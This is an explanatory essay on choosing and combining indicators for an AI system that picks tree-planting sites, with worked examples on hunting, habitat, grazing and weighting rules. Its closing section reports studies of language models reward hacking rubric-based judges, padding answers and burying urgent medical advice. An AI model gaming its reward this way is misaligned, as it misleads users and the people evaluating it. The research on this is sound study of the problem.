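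A new indicator is useful only if it adds information. Jacobs and Wallach quote a warning that a new measure that captures exactly what an old one did "is probably unnecessary". The company can consider which results from a proposed indicator would lead it to a different decision than its present indicators would. If it can't think of any, it probably doesn't need the indicator.

Duplicate indicators can also distort decisions when the company adds its scores together. Suppose one planting plan scores 8 for carbon and 2 for hunting, while another scores 4 for carbon and 5 for hunting. The first plan wins by 10 to 9. If the company adds a second hunting indicator, such as how far hunters have to walk, and each plan scores the same on it as on the first, the second plan wins by 14 to 12 because the company has doubled the weight on hunting without deciding to. It may have good reasons to give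 hunting more weight, but it should do so openly.

Two indicators that agree today may diverge once the system starts acting on one of them. Hunting area and winter game might rise and fall together until the company spares a large area with no deer. So before dropping a duplicate completely, the company could leave it out of the score but still measure it every few years as a check. Manheim compares this kind of monitoring to hearing a strange noise from a car engine. The driver knows there is a fault, even if the noise may not help her find it.

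With dozens of indicators, real warnings are hard to tell from false alarms. Suppose each indicator has a 5% chance of crossing its warning threshold in a year when nothing is wrong, and the indicators vary independently. The company would get at least one false alarm in about 26% of such years with 6 indicators. With 30, it would get one in about 79%, and its managers might soon learn to ignore the warnings.

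Averaging the 30 indicators would produce fewer alarms but could hide a disaster. If each runs from 0 to 100 and has equal weight, the complete loss of winter hunting could lower the average by at most 3.3 points. An average can also mislead when groups differ in size. Manheim cites education rankings in which a place with worse overall results did better for every group of pupils. Adding indicators also creates more opportunities for cheating, and offers little protection if people can cheat on all of them in the same way, as when pupils copy their answers in every subject.

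No formula gives the right number of indicators. The forest company might reasonably start with six: carbon, winter game, disease, flood damage, a say in decisions, and wildlife. It could record others without setting thresholds, and add one to the main set if it revealed something the six had missed.

### A completed indicator record

The company should write down each indicator's definition and the reasons for choosing it, so that a later team can tell whether those reasons still hold. The record also needs a threshold for action. Rismani and colleagues found that even when researchers gave a criterion for interpreting a measure, they seldom discussed where to set the threshold. Some criteria were vague, such as the requirement that good explanations be "sparse". The record below is for the hunters' concern and uses invented figures.

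| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Concern | "If you plant the valley, we will have no meat in winter." Hunters in three villages raised it |
| Chosen reading | Food: hunting households can still get game regularly in winter |
| Reason for the choice | These households have no other reliable supply of meat from December to February, and the hunters agreed to this reading |
| Other readings | Area of hunting ground, which is a poor guide to how much game people get; hunting customs, which the company will discuss with elders each year and not score |
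| Indicator | Percentage of hunting households that ate locally hunted game in at least three of the last four weeks |
| Who counts | All 60 households that hunted in either of the two winters before planting, including any that later give up |
| Source and schedule | An outside interviewer visits every household in late February, on a date that nobody announces |
| Comparison | 60 hunting households in similar villages with no planting nearby |
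| Starting level | 78% near the planting and 75% in the comparison villages, averaged over two winters |
| Usual variation | About 5 percentage points between winters |
| Largest plausible effect | A fall of about 30 points if the hunters lose the whole valley |
| Threshold | A fall from the starting level that is at least 15 points larger than the fall in the comparison villages |
| Example | A fall from 78% to 58% near the planting and from 75% to 72% elsewhere gives a difference of 17 points, which crosses the threshold |
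| Action | The company stops new planting on winter hunting ground and meets the hunters before choosing more plots |
| Known weaknesses | It relies on memory and omits the amount of game; opponents of the project may under-report; managers may treat a 14-point fall as permitted |
| Checks | A count of deer carcasses, and second interviews with ten households a week later |
| Cost | 120 interviews of 20 minutes, or 40 hours a year, plus travel and checks |
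| Person responsible | The head of site selection, who can stop planting |
| Review | Every two years, or sooner if deer disease, a new road or a change in hunting law affects the villages |

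## Why social and ecological indicators are hard to identify

The winter game indicator is an easy case because hunters could describe the harm in advance, it would show up within a year, and the company had figures from two winters before the planting. Much of what people want from a forest is harder to track. Trees take decades to grow, herds and wild animals cross boundaries, and often nobody recorded what the land was like before planting.

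### Decades of planting in northern India

In *Limited effects of tree planting on forest canopy cover and rural livelihoods*, Coleman, Schultz and colleagues (2021) studied Kangra, a district in the Indian state of Himachal Pradesh. With villagers' help, they mapped 430 plantations that the forest department established between 1965 and 2018. They then used satellite images from six years between 1991 and 2018 to estimate how much of each plantation had broadleaf trees and how much had dense canopy, with tree crowns covering more than 40% of the ground.

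The department planted these areas at different times, so the researchers could compare land before and after planting, and new plantations with old ones. They allowed for slope, elevation, size and distance from a road, and for changes that affected a whole local government area in the same year.

Older plantations had no more dense canopy than new ones, even after 20 years. Broadleaf cover was about 10% lower in 20-year-old plantations than in new ones, and local people rely on broadleaf trees for firewood and animal fodder. The planting might still have helped by stopping a decline in canopy, but the researchers found no pattern of canopy falling before the planting and levelling off afterwards.

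Kangra was a promising place for tree planting because it has strong local participation in forestry and clear rules about who may use the land. Coleman and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor results. Farms and pasture took up most of the open land, so foresters planted mainly where trees already stood. The forest department also rewarded its staff for the number of trees planted, an incomplete target, rather than for keeping trees alive. This may have led them to choose species that survive neglect over species that villagers want.

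### Carbon, water and heat

The type of forest matters as well as the amount. Hua, Bruijnzeel and Meli (2022) compared tree plantations with native forests in *The biodiversity and ecosystem service contributions and trade-offs of forest restoration approaches*, using 25,950 matched pairs of measurements from 264 studies in 53 countries. Native forests stored more carbon, provided more water, and did especially well at preventing soil erosion and supporting biodiversity, but plantations produced more wood. Young plantations with few species did particularly badly in dry regions.

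This is encouraging for a company with a carbon target, because choosing native forest over a plantation tends to improve several other things too. But the company's system decides where to plant, not what to plant, and the plot with the most carbon potential could be a grassland full of rare birds. And if the company counts only the carbon stored in the first ten years, a fast-growing plantation may score higher than a native forest that would eventually store more.

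Carbon is also incomplete as a climate target. Trees change how much sunlight the land reflects (its albedo). Snow-covered pasture reflects most sunlight, while dark conifers above the snow absorb much of it as heat. This warming cancels part of the benefit of the carbon the trees store.

Suppose that over 50 years, trees on an upland plot would store 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare, but would also darken the surface, causing as much warming as emitting 200 tonnes. Trees on a lowland plot would store 220 tonnes per hectare, and the darkening would cause as much warming as emitting 30 tonnes. The upland plot scores higher on carbon stored, although its net benefit is 100 tonnes per hectare, compared with 190 for the lowland plot.

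Satellites can measure reflected light, so the company could add albedo to its score fairly easily. Choosing a date for the comparison is harder. The surface darkens as soon as the canopy closes, but carbon builds up slowly, so the upland trees might cause net warming for their first 20 years and net cooling later.

### Effects that take years to appear

In Kangra, Coleman and colleagues expected canopy changes to become visible five to nine years after planting. A company that chooses new plots every spring would choose at least five times before it could see how the first plots had turned out.

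The harms and benefits of a plantation also arrive at different times. The forest department fences new plantations for five years and bans grazing inside, so herders lose pasture immediately. Any firewood comes much later, and there may not be much of it. On average, 35-year-old plantations had only 0.61 more firewood users among the surveyed households than 11-year-old ones. A survey in year three would record mostly harms, and a company could reasonably object that it was too early to judge. By the time the benefits could be judged, the people who chose the site might have left.

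One response is to look for early measurements that predict later results. *Predicting the long-term social and ecological impacts of tree-planting programs* (2021) identifies and tests such "predictive proxy indicators" for community planting projects in northern India. A company could use them to notice problems while a project still has money and staff.

Early indicators are less suitable as targets because, like other correlated proxies, they may stop predicting results once people aim at them. If a tree-planting company paid its staff for every sapling alive after two years, the staff would have a reason to plant the hardiest species, and early survival might no longer predict much about firewood or birds.

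### Harm outside the boundary

When a company fences off pasture, grazing can shift to the land that remains open. Suppose 200 goats graze 100 hectares and the company fences off 40. If the herders keep all their goats, the number per hectare on the remaining land rises from 2 to 3.3, and the grass there wears out while the fenced grass recovers. Firewood cutting can shift in the same way. If a plantation stores 1,000 tonnes of carbon, but families who used to cut wood there clear trees holding 600 tonnes from the next hillside, the net gain is 400 tonnes.

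The Kangra study could not have detected this, because it measured canopy only inside the plantations. To find displaced harm, the company has to know where people go when they lose access to a plot. Herders can usually tell the company, which can then measure those places too.

Displacement also undermines comparisons with other villages. Suppose planting reduces the share of hunting families with enough game by 20 points in the nearest villages. Some of their hunters move to land used by the comparison villages, where the share falls by 8 points. The company would calculate an effect of 12 points, even though the project caused both declines. Comparison villages should therefore be too far away for displaced hunters to reach but similar in climate and income, and few villages may meet these conditions.

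Some displacement happens through trade, so surveys near the planting site will not detect it. If planting cuts off a sawmill's timber supply, the sawmill may buy logs from another country.

Harm can also occur in parts of the programme that nobody has studied, so good results from one well-run district are weak evidence about the rest. Coleman and colleagues noted no reports of planting projects taking people's land in Kangra, unlike in some other parts of India. The Wire's *Beyond Tree Planting* reports that planting drives have harmed people in the state of Odisha and in Himachal Pradesh, the state that includes Kangra.

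### Sudden changes

A gradual change in the land can suddenly alter what people get from it. Suppose a village stream flows through the dry season because the water table is 70 centimetres above the stream bed. Each time the company plants another tenth of the valley, the trees lower the water table by 20 centimetres. The stream still flows after three rounds of planting but dries up after the fourth.

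An indicator that records whether the stream is flowing in May would show no problem three times and then a disaster. The water level in a well would show the decline from the first round. So where the company suspects a threshold, it should measure the quantity that changes gradually, even if villagers care only about the stream.

Thresholds also make it harder to choose indicators by sensitivity. The villagers lose nothing from the first 60 centimetres, so an estimate of how much they value the water table would be close to zero until just before the stream dries up. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantees don't cover cases like this, because they require each extra unit of an attribute to add no more value than the one before.

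Regular fires keep some grasslands open by killing young trees. If planted trees shade out the grass, fires have less fuel and more young trees survive, so the grassland may not return even if the company fells some of the trees.

A time lag makes this worse. If the water table takes five years to respond, the company could plant four tenths of the valley before the water level in the well changed. When nobody knows where the threshold is, the safest plan is probably to plant a small part of the valley and wait.

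Some thresholds exist only in the measurement, such as the 40% cut-off for dense canopy in the Kangra study. A plantation whose canopy cover rose from 15% to 35%, or from 45% to 70%, would show no gain, though it would probably store more carbon. The study's results are strong evidence that planting did not create much new dense forest, but they don't rule out growth that didn't cross the cut-off.

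### No record of how things were

To measure a change, the company needs to know the starting point. Kangra had no list or map of its plantations, so Coleman and colleagues found them through interviews. They recorded 1,250 but mapped only 430, most of them larger than five hectares.

The canopy record was also thin. Clouds limited the researchers to six years of satellite images. The official canopy maps they used for reference began in 2001, so they had to interpret the 1990s images with later maps, and they acknowledge that the older estimates are less certain. Even a complete record would not have shown which birds or medicinal plants were there, because 30-metre pixels are too coarse.

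The data on people's livelihoods were even more limited. The researchers interviewed 2,400 households, but only once, in 2018 and 2019. They could show that people used some plantations more than others, but not whether families were better or worse off than before the planting, which a later survey can't establish either.

A baseline can also be measured too late to show what was normal. *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* (van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert, 2023) describes a well-being survey at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands that began in June 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic had already confined students to their homes. Average life satisfaction fell from 6.4 out of 10 to 5.3 in March 2021 and recovered to 6.1 by November. The university could see that students were nearly back to their June 2020 level, but not whether that level had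 been normal.

A forest company can avoid this problem on land it hasn't planted yet by surveying more plots than it intends to plant, then later comparing the planted plots with the unplanted ones. On land it has already planted, it can combine old images with what residents remember, but a 70-year-old may remember the valley in an earlier state than a 20-year-old does.

### Disagreement about what is good

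Even with perfect records, people may disagree about which changes are improvements. In Kangra, a shift from broadleaf to needleleaf trees could suit a forester who has to meet a planting target but hurt a family that needs fodder. Schiff and colleagues point out that the goals of different groups do not always conflict. *Using machine learning to uncover synergies between forest restoration and livelihood support*, by Rana, Fischer and colleagues, uses four decades of plantation data from northern India to look for conditions in which forest cover and livelihoods improve together, and conditions in which one improves at the other's expense.

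People also disagree about whether some land should have trees at all. Meenakshi Kapoor, an environmental policy researcher quoted in Eos' *The Limits to Tree Planting in the Indian Himalayas*, questions the assumption that all unforested land is suitable for planting. Dialogue Earth's *India was a tree planting laboratory for 200 years* argues that restoring ecosystems with few trees matters too, and that benefits to people and the environment are a better measure of success than canopy seen from above.

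Choosing an indicator means taking a side in these disputes. If the company measures "percentage of land with tree cover", every grassland counts as a failure. More data won't settle whether it should, so the company should find out who disagrees with an indicator before treating a rise in it as progress.

### People who do not want to be measured

Some people have good reasons to avoid a survey. Hunters may fear that a map of their winter ground will attract other hunters or lead officials to restrict their hunting. A community may keep the location of a sacred site secret.

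The rules in Kangra could have led households to hide some of their grazing. Some communities removed the fences and grazed their animals inside during the five-year ban, so telling interviewers which plantations a household used could mean admitting that it had broken the rules. If families concealed their use of young plantations, the survey would have exaggerated how much use increases with a plantation's age. Coleman and colleagues' interviewers visited people at home and kept others from interfering, which may have encouraged honest answers.

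Many people don't respond to surveys. In November 2021, 1,492 of Delft's 27,270 students, or about 5%, completed the survey. Most of the others were probably busy or tired of surveys rather than opposed to this one. But if unhappy students were less likely to answer, the average was too high, and no one can tell that from the survey alone. Partly to protect privacy, the researchers kept answers anonymous and did not follow individuals over time, so they could not tell whether the students who had been unhappy in March were the ones who felt better in November.

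The forest company can ask for less information. A village could mark a large area as closed to planting without saying which part matters or why. The company could record harm for whole villages instead of households, or let villagers keep the detailed data themselves. When people decline to answer, the company should record a refusal rather than a zero, because the scoring formula would treat a zero as meaning that nobody used the land.

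### Why biodiversity has no single measure

Suppose the company is deciding whether to leave a small grassland alone, plant a mixture of native trees there, or plant pines. An ecologist predicts how many birds would live there under each plan and compares the predictions with the number in an undisturbed grassland nearby.

| Birds | Undisturbed grassland | Leave alone | Native trees | Pines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
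| Larks | 40 | 36 | 10 | 0 |
| Pipits | 30 | 27 | 6 | 0 |
| Partridges | 20 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Bustards | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Woodland birds | 0 | 0 | 44, of five species | 150, of two species |
| **Species count** | 4 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| **Abundance (all birds)** | 100 | 85 | 66 | 150 |
| **Intactness** | 100% | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Intactness here is the share of each original species that remains, averaged across species. If the land is left alone, 90% of the larks, 90% of the pipits, 80% of the partridges and 60% of the bustards remain, so intactness is 80%.

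Each measure favours a different plan. Native trees have the most species, pines have the most birds, and leaving the grassland alone keeps it most intact. One bustard adds as much to the species count as 36 larks, so the count would not change if the bustards fell from ten to one. Abundance counts rare and common birds equally.

Intactness seems the best of the three measures for this site because it reflects the loss of the grassland birds. But the score depends on what the ecologist treats as the original state. If the land was native woodland 300 years ago and she uses that as her reference, the grassland scores zero and the native trees score highest. Choosing between grassland and woodland as the reference raises the earlier dispute about whether the land should have trees. All three measures also cover only birds, and a site can lose its orchids or beetles while its birds do well.

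If the company is concerned about bustards, it should count them. If it is concerned about wildlife in general, it could report all three measures separately and explain any disagreement between them, since adding them together would hide it.

### Why community well-being has no single measure

Measures of well-being can disagree in the same way. Suppose ten households each earn $200 a month, including $40 from goats that graze on common land. The company leases the land and plants it, so all ten lose the goat income. It also hires one person from each of six households for two years, at $100 a month each.

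| Measure | Before planting | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average monthly income | $200 | $220 | $160 |
| Average satisfaction with life, out of 10 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Households with a secure right to graze the land | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the first year, income has risen, average satisfaction is unchanged and access to land has disappeared. The average is unchanged because a rise from 6 to 7 among the six households with jobs offsets a drop to 4.5 among the other four. When the jobs end, every household is poorer than it was at the start, and only the land indicator had pointed to this risk.

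Access to land is not always the best measure. A family might happily exchange a right to poor pasture for a permanent job. The company also has to define access correctly. The government owns all the planted land in Kangra, so counting landowners would make it look as if villagers had nothing to lose, even though they depend on the right to use that land.

Households' use of plantations is also hard to interpret. Of the households that Coleman and colleagues interviewed, 42% used at least one plantation for firewood, fodder or grazing, but only 9% of those users rated their dependence on it as medium or high. Low dependence might mean that the plantations offer little, or that families have better sources elsewhere.

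In the Delft survey, life satisfaction in November 2021 was only 0.3 points below its June 2020 level. But the share of students who felt part of a community at the university had fallen from 44% to 26%, and the share who were optimistic about the future from 61% to 36%. Different students answered each time, so some of the change may reflect who took part. A university that tracked only life satisfaction might have concluded that the problem was nearly over.

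### Ready-made lists

A company that doesn't want to work all this out itself can start from a published list of indicators, such as the three recent ones described below.

*Broadening the perspective for sustainable AI* (Rohde, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) proposes 67 indicators under 19 criteria. They cover the social, ecological and economic effects of AI systems and how organisations govern those systems. Most of the 22 ecological indicators concern energy, emissions and hardware. One is a "sustainable target function", which at least prompts a company to examine its target, but the list doesn't define what such a target should contain. The list has no indicator for biodiversity or land.

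*Toward Responsible AI Use* (Thelisson, Mika and colleagues, 2023) presents a questionnaire that draws on planetary boundaries, nine limits beyond which human activity may destabilise the Earth's natural systems. Following the economist Kate Raworth, it combines these limits with minimum standards for human life. The questionnaire has a category for biodiversity and ecosystems, so the forest company could report damage to habitats. But its category for health and well-being covers only the organisation's employees, which leaves out the hunters. The score also depends on the company's own answers.

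Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose measuring physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, using both surveys and existing records. Their examples include food security, species viability and how environmental burdens fall on different communities. Their proposal comes closest to what the forest project needs, though their examples don't include secure access to land.

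| List | Most useful to the forest company | Main gap for the forest company | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rohde and colleagues | Checks on governance, complaints and the system's own energy use | Biodiversity and land | Four organisations tried a questionnaire, but the results are confidential |
| Thelisson and colleagues | A prompt to consider habitats, pollution and natural resources | The well-being of people outside the company | The researchers offer an app for companies to test |
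| Ruan and colleagues | A broad range of human and ecological outcomes | Secure access to land | No field trial, and no data behind the weights |

No published evidence shows that using any of these lists improved an AI system's effects on people or nature. Ruan and colleagues say their measure isn't ready to serve as an automatic reward for AI systems. Rohde and colleagues acknowledge that their indicators don't fully capture how technology affects people and nature together. Those joint effects are the main issue when a system decides where to plant trees.

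### Standard lists or local indicators

Standard indicators make comparison possible. If every restoration company reported the same measure of bird intactness, a government could compare their projects, and a company would find it harder to pick whichever measure made it look good. A standard list, like the domains in IEEE 7010, can also remind a team of something it has overlooked.

Local indicators are better at showing what to do. A standard life satisfaction score may show that students are unhappy, but not why. Van der Maden and colleagues therefore built their survey with students, staff and university leaders. It included questions on topics that general well-being surveys usually omit, such as the home workspace. The workspace was a strong predictor of well-being, and the university paid for desks and chairs.

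The researchers also compared their local survey with two established ones by randomly assigning 2,062 students to one of the three. Answers to the local survey accounted for 75% of the variation in students' life satisfaction, compared with 51% and 42% for the established surveys. Students found the local survey more engaging and worthwhile, but also more exhausting. It took them nearly eight minutes on average, about two minutes longer than the others.

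This comparison is somewhat biased towards the local survey, because its designers had used earlier rounds to find out which questions predicted life satisfaction, the outcome on which they then compared the surveys. With only its tick-box items, the local survey accounted for 53%, about the same as the better of the established ones. The researchers tested the questions, not the whole programme, and did not measure whether the desks or any other action made students happier.

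The researchers also needed a standard question to make the comparison, so every student rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 before starting one of the surveys. The forest company could likewise ask every village the same question about life satisfaction and use the same bird survey on every site, then add indicators that each village chooses. The winter game score would help the company decide what to do in one valley, and the shared measures would show whether that valley was doing worse than others. A village that doesn't hunt would need a different local indicator, and the company couldn't compare that score directly with the hunters'.

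## Adding an indicator to the target, or replacing the target

Once the forest company has measured habitat, grazing and winter game, it has to decide how its system will use the figures. Different methods can select different plots, even when everyone accepts the measurements.

### Four sites and six plans

Suppose the company can afford to plant two of four sites, each covering two square kilometres. An ecologist has predicted how much carbon each would store over 30 years and how planting would change the area of good bird habitat. The company also knows what share of each site herders use for grazing, but it hasn't put that into any formula yet.

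| Site | Carbon (thousand tonnes) | Habitat change (km²) | Share used for grazing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| B | 10 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | 8 | +0.5 | 0.1 |
| D | 6 | +0.7 | 0.4 |

The next table adds up the figures for each pair. A grazing total of 0.6 means an area equal to 60% of one site.

| Plan | Carbon | Habitat | Grazing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 22 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| A and C | 20 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
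| A and D | 18 | +0.1 | 0.9 |
| B and C | 18 | +0.3 | 0.2 |
| B and D | 16 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| C and D | 14 | +1.2 | 0.5 |

If the company targets carbon alone, it picks the A and B plan, which destroys the most habitat. Adding habitat as a second indicator lets it rule out only the A and D plan, because the B and C plan stores as much carbon and gains more habitat. The other five plans are Pareto-optimal on these two indicators, meaning no other plan is better on one without being worse on the other. To choose among them, the company has to decide how much each indicator matters.

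### Replacing the target

The simplest change is to maximise habitat instead of carbon. The system then picks C and D, which gains 1.2 square kilometres of habitat but stores 8,000 tonnes less carbon than A and B. The target is still incomplete, because it now omits carbon. If a fifth site offered slightly more habitat than C but stored no carbon, the system would pick it.

Replacing the target makes sense when the old measure is wrong for its purpose and the new one measures what the old one was meant to measure. The company could replace carbon stored with net climate benefit, which subtracts the warming caused by a darker surface. In the health-care study, predicting illness instead of cost was also a replacement, since hospitals had used cost only as a stand-in for need. But bird habitat is not a better measure of carbon, so the company probably wants to measure both.

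### Adding a weighted term

A weighted sum keeps the old target and adds the new indicator, multiplied by a weight w:

score = carbon + w × habitat

Here w is the number of thousand tonnes of carbon that the company would give up for one more square kilometre of habitat.

| Weight | A and B | A and C | B and C | C and D | System picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 18.0 | 14.0 | A and B |
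| 2 | 20.4 | 19.8 | 18.6 | 16.4 | A and B |
| 4 | 18.8 | 19.6 | 19.2 | 18.8 | A and C |
| 5 | 18.0 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 20.0 | C and D |

With a weight of 2, the company could truthfully say that its system now considers wildlife, but it would plant the same sites as before. The selected sites change only when the weight passes about 2.86, and again at about 4.62.

No weight w gives the pair B and C the highest score. The pair outscores A and C only when 18 + 0.3w > 20 − 0.1w, so w must be above 5. It outscores C and D only when 18 + 0.3w > 14 + 1.2w, so w must be below 4.44.

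A weighted sum never picks B and C because it gives a plan no higher a score than an average of other plans with the same totals. If the company drew lots, with a two-thirds chance of planting A and C and a one-third chance of planting C and D, it could expect 18,000 tonnes of carbon and 0.33 square kilometres of habitat. That is slightly better than B and C, so at least one of the two plans in the lottery always scores higher. But the company plants only once, and it may care a great deal whether it loses or gains habitat.

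If a square kilometre of habitat is worth the same amount of carbon however much habitat is left, the plan "B and C" is never the best one, and using a weighted sum loses nothing. Weighted sums suit things that people would exchange at a fairly steady rate, such as planting costs and timber income. They suit habitat less well if losing the first hectare hardly matters but losing the last wipes out a species.

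### Setting a constraint

The company can instead keep carbon as the target and set a minimum for habitat:

maximise carbon, subject to habitat ≥ 0.2

Of the three plans that meet this limit, the plan with B and C stores the most carbon. It stores 18,000 tonnes instead of 22,000, a loss the company can state openly to the people who have to accept it. If the minimum is raised to 0.4, the best plan is B and D, with 16,000 tonnes. At 0.6, it is C and D, with 14,000.

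A constraint fits when there is a level the company must not cross, such as a legal limit, a promise to a village or the smallest area in which a bird can breed. It fits less well when more is always better, because the system gets no credit for exceeding the minimum. The company also needs to justify the limit it chooses. With a minimum of zero instead of 0.2, A and D would tie with B and C on carbon, and the system might plant the land that herders use most.

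The company also has to decide whether the limit applies to the total or to each site. If it applies to the total, the gain of 0.5 at C makes up for the loss of 0.2 at B. But if B's lost habitat is the only place in the district where bustards breed, new habitat for other birds at C does not replace it. Requiring every site to avoid a loss would leave only C and D.

### Strict order and the worst score

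Under a strict order, the system chooses the best plan on one indicator and uses the next only to break ties. With carbon first, it picks A and B, and with habitat first, it picks C and D. Exact ties are rare when an indicator has decimal places, so the second indicator seldom affects the choice. The company can fix this by allowing a margin, so that the system picks the best plan for habitat among those close to the highest carbon total. With a 10% margin, it picks A and C, and with a 20% margin, it picks B and C.

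Ranking the indicators in a strict order makes sense when no amount of one thing would justify losing another. The company could rule out every plan that touches a burial ground, however many trees it would add, and then compare the rest on carbon.

Another rule is to judge each plan by its worst score. The company first puts both indicators on a scale from 0, for the worst of the six plans, to 1, for the best:

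maximise the smaller of (scaled carbon, scaled habitat)

The B and C plan scores 0.5 for carbon and 0.55 for habitat. Its worst score, 0.5, is the highest of any plan, ahead of A and D at 0.45 and A and C at 0.35. Choosing the plan with the highest worst score makes sense when failure on any indicator would be unacceptable. It also suits a company that has several measures of the same thing and doesn't know which is wrong. But this rule judges each plan only by its lowest score, so one unreliable survey could determine where the company plants.

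### What the formulas still ignore

None of these rules accounts for grazing. Choosing B and C takes land equal to 0.2 of a site from the herders, while choosing C and D takes 0.5. The habitat constraint selected the best plan for herders only by luck, since it would have selected the same plan even if they had used 90% of site B.

Suppose the company now adds grazing to the weighted sum:

score = carbon + 4 × habitat − 2 × grazing

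B and C wins with 18.8, against 18.4 for A and C and 17.8 for C and D. Adding a third indicator makes this plan the winner, which no weighting of carbon and habitat alone could do. So when people keep preferring a plan that the formula never ranks first, the company might look for an omitted attribute before concluding that the preference is unreasonable.

The grazing term is also incomplete, because it counts land but not the families who depend on it. Whether the next gap is worth filling depends on how much people would gain from filling it now, which is what sensitivity measures.

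### Units and scaling

The effect of a weight depends on the units of the indicators. If the company recorded carbon in tonnes, site A's figure would be 12,000, and a weight of 5 on habitat would have no noticeable effect. The company would need a weight of 5,000 to make the same choice as before.

Many index makers avoid mixed units by putting every indicator on a common scale. Thelisson and colleagues list the usual methods: ranking, measuring the distance from a target or from the best performer, counting standard deviations from the average, and rescaling between a minimum and a maximum. Each method introduces weights that people may not have discussed. On the scale from 0 to 1 used above, a range of 8,000 tonnes of carbon counts as much as a range of 2 square kilometres of habitat. Giving the two scores equal weight is therefore the same as setting w to 4, and the system picks A and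 C.

These hidden weights can shift when the list of options changes. Suppose someone proposes site E, which would store 8,000 tonnes but destroy 1.4 square kilometres of habitat. No sensible rule would pick it, but pairing it with A widens the habitat range from 2 to 3.2, which reduces the hidden weight from 4 to 2.5. The system then switches to A and B. The company can prevent this by fixing the ends of each scale in advance, for example at the smallest and largest changes an ecologist considers possible.

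The worst-score rule has the same problem. If the company scales carbon as a share of the highest total and keeps the habitat scale unchanged, the rule picks B and D instead of B and C.

The type of average also affects the choice. Thelisson and colleagues use a weighted arithmetic mean, which they describe as more common than the geometric mean. An arithmetic mean lets a high score on one indicator make up for a zero on another. The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product, so a zero on either gives a zero overall. With the original 0-to-1 scales and equal weights, the choice is A and C under the arithmetic mean and B and C under the geometric mean, though only narrowly.

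### Who chooses the weights

An ecologist can measure how much habitat would be lost by planting on site A, but not how much carbon would make up for the loss, because that depends on what people value and whose losses they are willing to accept. Leaving an indicator out of the target is also a value judgement, because it gives that indicator a weight of zero.

Thelisson and colleagues published the weights in their index for organisations that use AI. The environment makes up half of the index, with climate change at 25% of the total and biodiversity at 2.5%, so an organisation could score zero on biodiversity and still get 97.5 out of 100. The researchers admit that people may see the weights as arbitrary, and they call for studies to justify them.

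The forest company could ask people directly how many tonnes of carbon a square kilometre of habitat is worth, but few would have an answer. It could ask them to divide 100 points between carbon and habitat, but the result would depend on how large a change in each they had in mind. Choosing between actual plans is probably easier. Someone who prefers A and C to A and B has a weight above 2.86. If she also prefers A and C to C and D, her weight is below 4.62.

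These questions can also show that a weighted sum is the wrong kind of formula. A herder may prefer the pair B and C to the pair A and C and to the pair C and D, although no weight on habitat fits those answers. His answers may still be consistent, because he may want a limit on habitat loss or be thinking about pasture, which the question left out.

The result also depends on whom the company asks. Suppose six of ten people would set the weight at 2 and the other four at 8. The average, 4.4, leads to A and C, which is nobody's first choice. The median, 2, leads to A and B, whatever the other four people answer. If the company asks only its engineers and customers, the herders have no influence on the weight. Neth compares attributes to parties bargaining over a fixed budget, where the proxy gets the best deal only for the parties it represents.

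Some disagreements about weights don't affect the plan. Every weight between 2.86 and 4.62 leads to A and C, so people don't need to agree on whether to use 3 or 4. The company should run its system with the full range of weights that people proposed and discuss which to use only if the plan changes within that range.

### Language models trained on many criteria

Developers of language models have also moved from single scores to targets with many parts. In rubric-based training, each question comes with a checklist, or rubric. A second model, called the judge, marks each item on it as met or not. The usual reward is a weighted sum:

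reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

The experiments of 2026 provide little evidence that a long checklist is hard to cheat, even though one might expect a trick that satisfies one item to fail the others.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. Three stronger models from different companies checked its answers but had no part in the training. The researchers counted how often all three disagreed when the training judge newly marked a criterion as met. With a weak judge, this rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Better measurement with a stronger judge prevented much of the cheating, as the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

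Using a strong judge did not make the rubric complete. In the medical run with that judge, outside models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, training raised the answers' completeness by 1.07 points but lowered their conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and accuracy by 0.85.

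As a possible explanation, Mahmoud and colleagues point out that about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% went to checking that it was true or had avoided a fault. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it can mislead. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also describes models that pad their answers with filler to satisfy completeness criteria. However, Mahmoud and colleagues' evidence is correlational, and they leave experiments with added penalties to later work.

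*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum itself. The researchers used a checklist to train a four-billion-parameter model on medical questions. They then scored it on coverage, which uses the same kind of criteria as the training, and on appropriateness, which uses criteria that doctors wrote and the training never included. They changed only how the reward combined the training criteria, except in the last row below, where they also changed the wording of the criteria.

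| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half, and changing the weights did not help. When someone wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, including one that the answer shouldn't bury the advice to seek care in a long text. Under a weighted sum, a model can miss the one decision that matters and make up the lost points with easy extras, much as carbon at site A makes up for its lost habitat.

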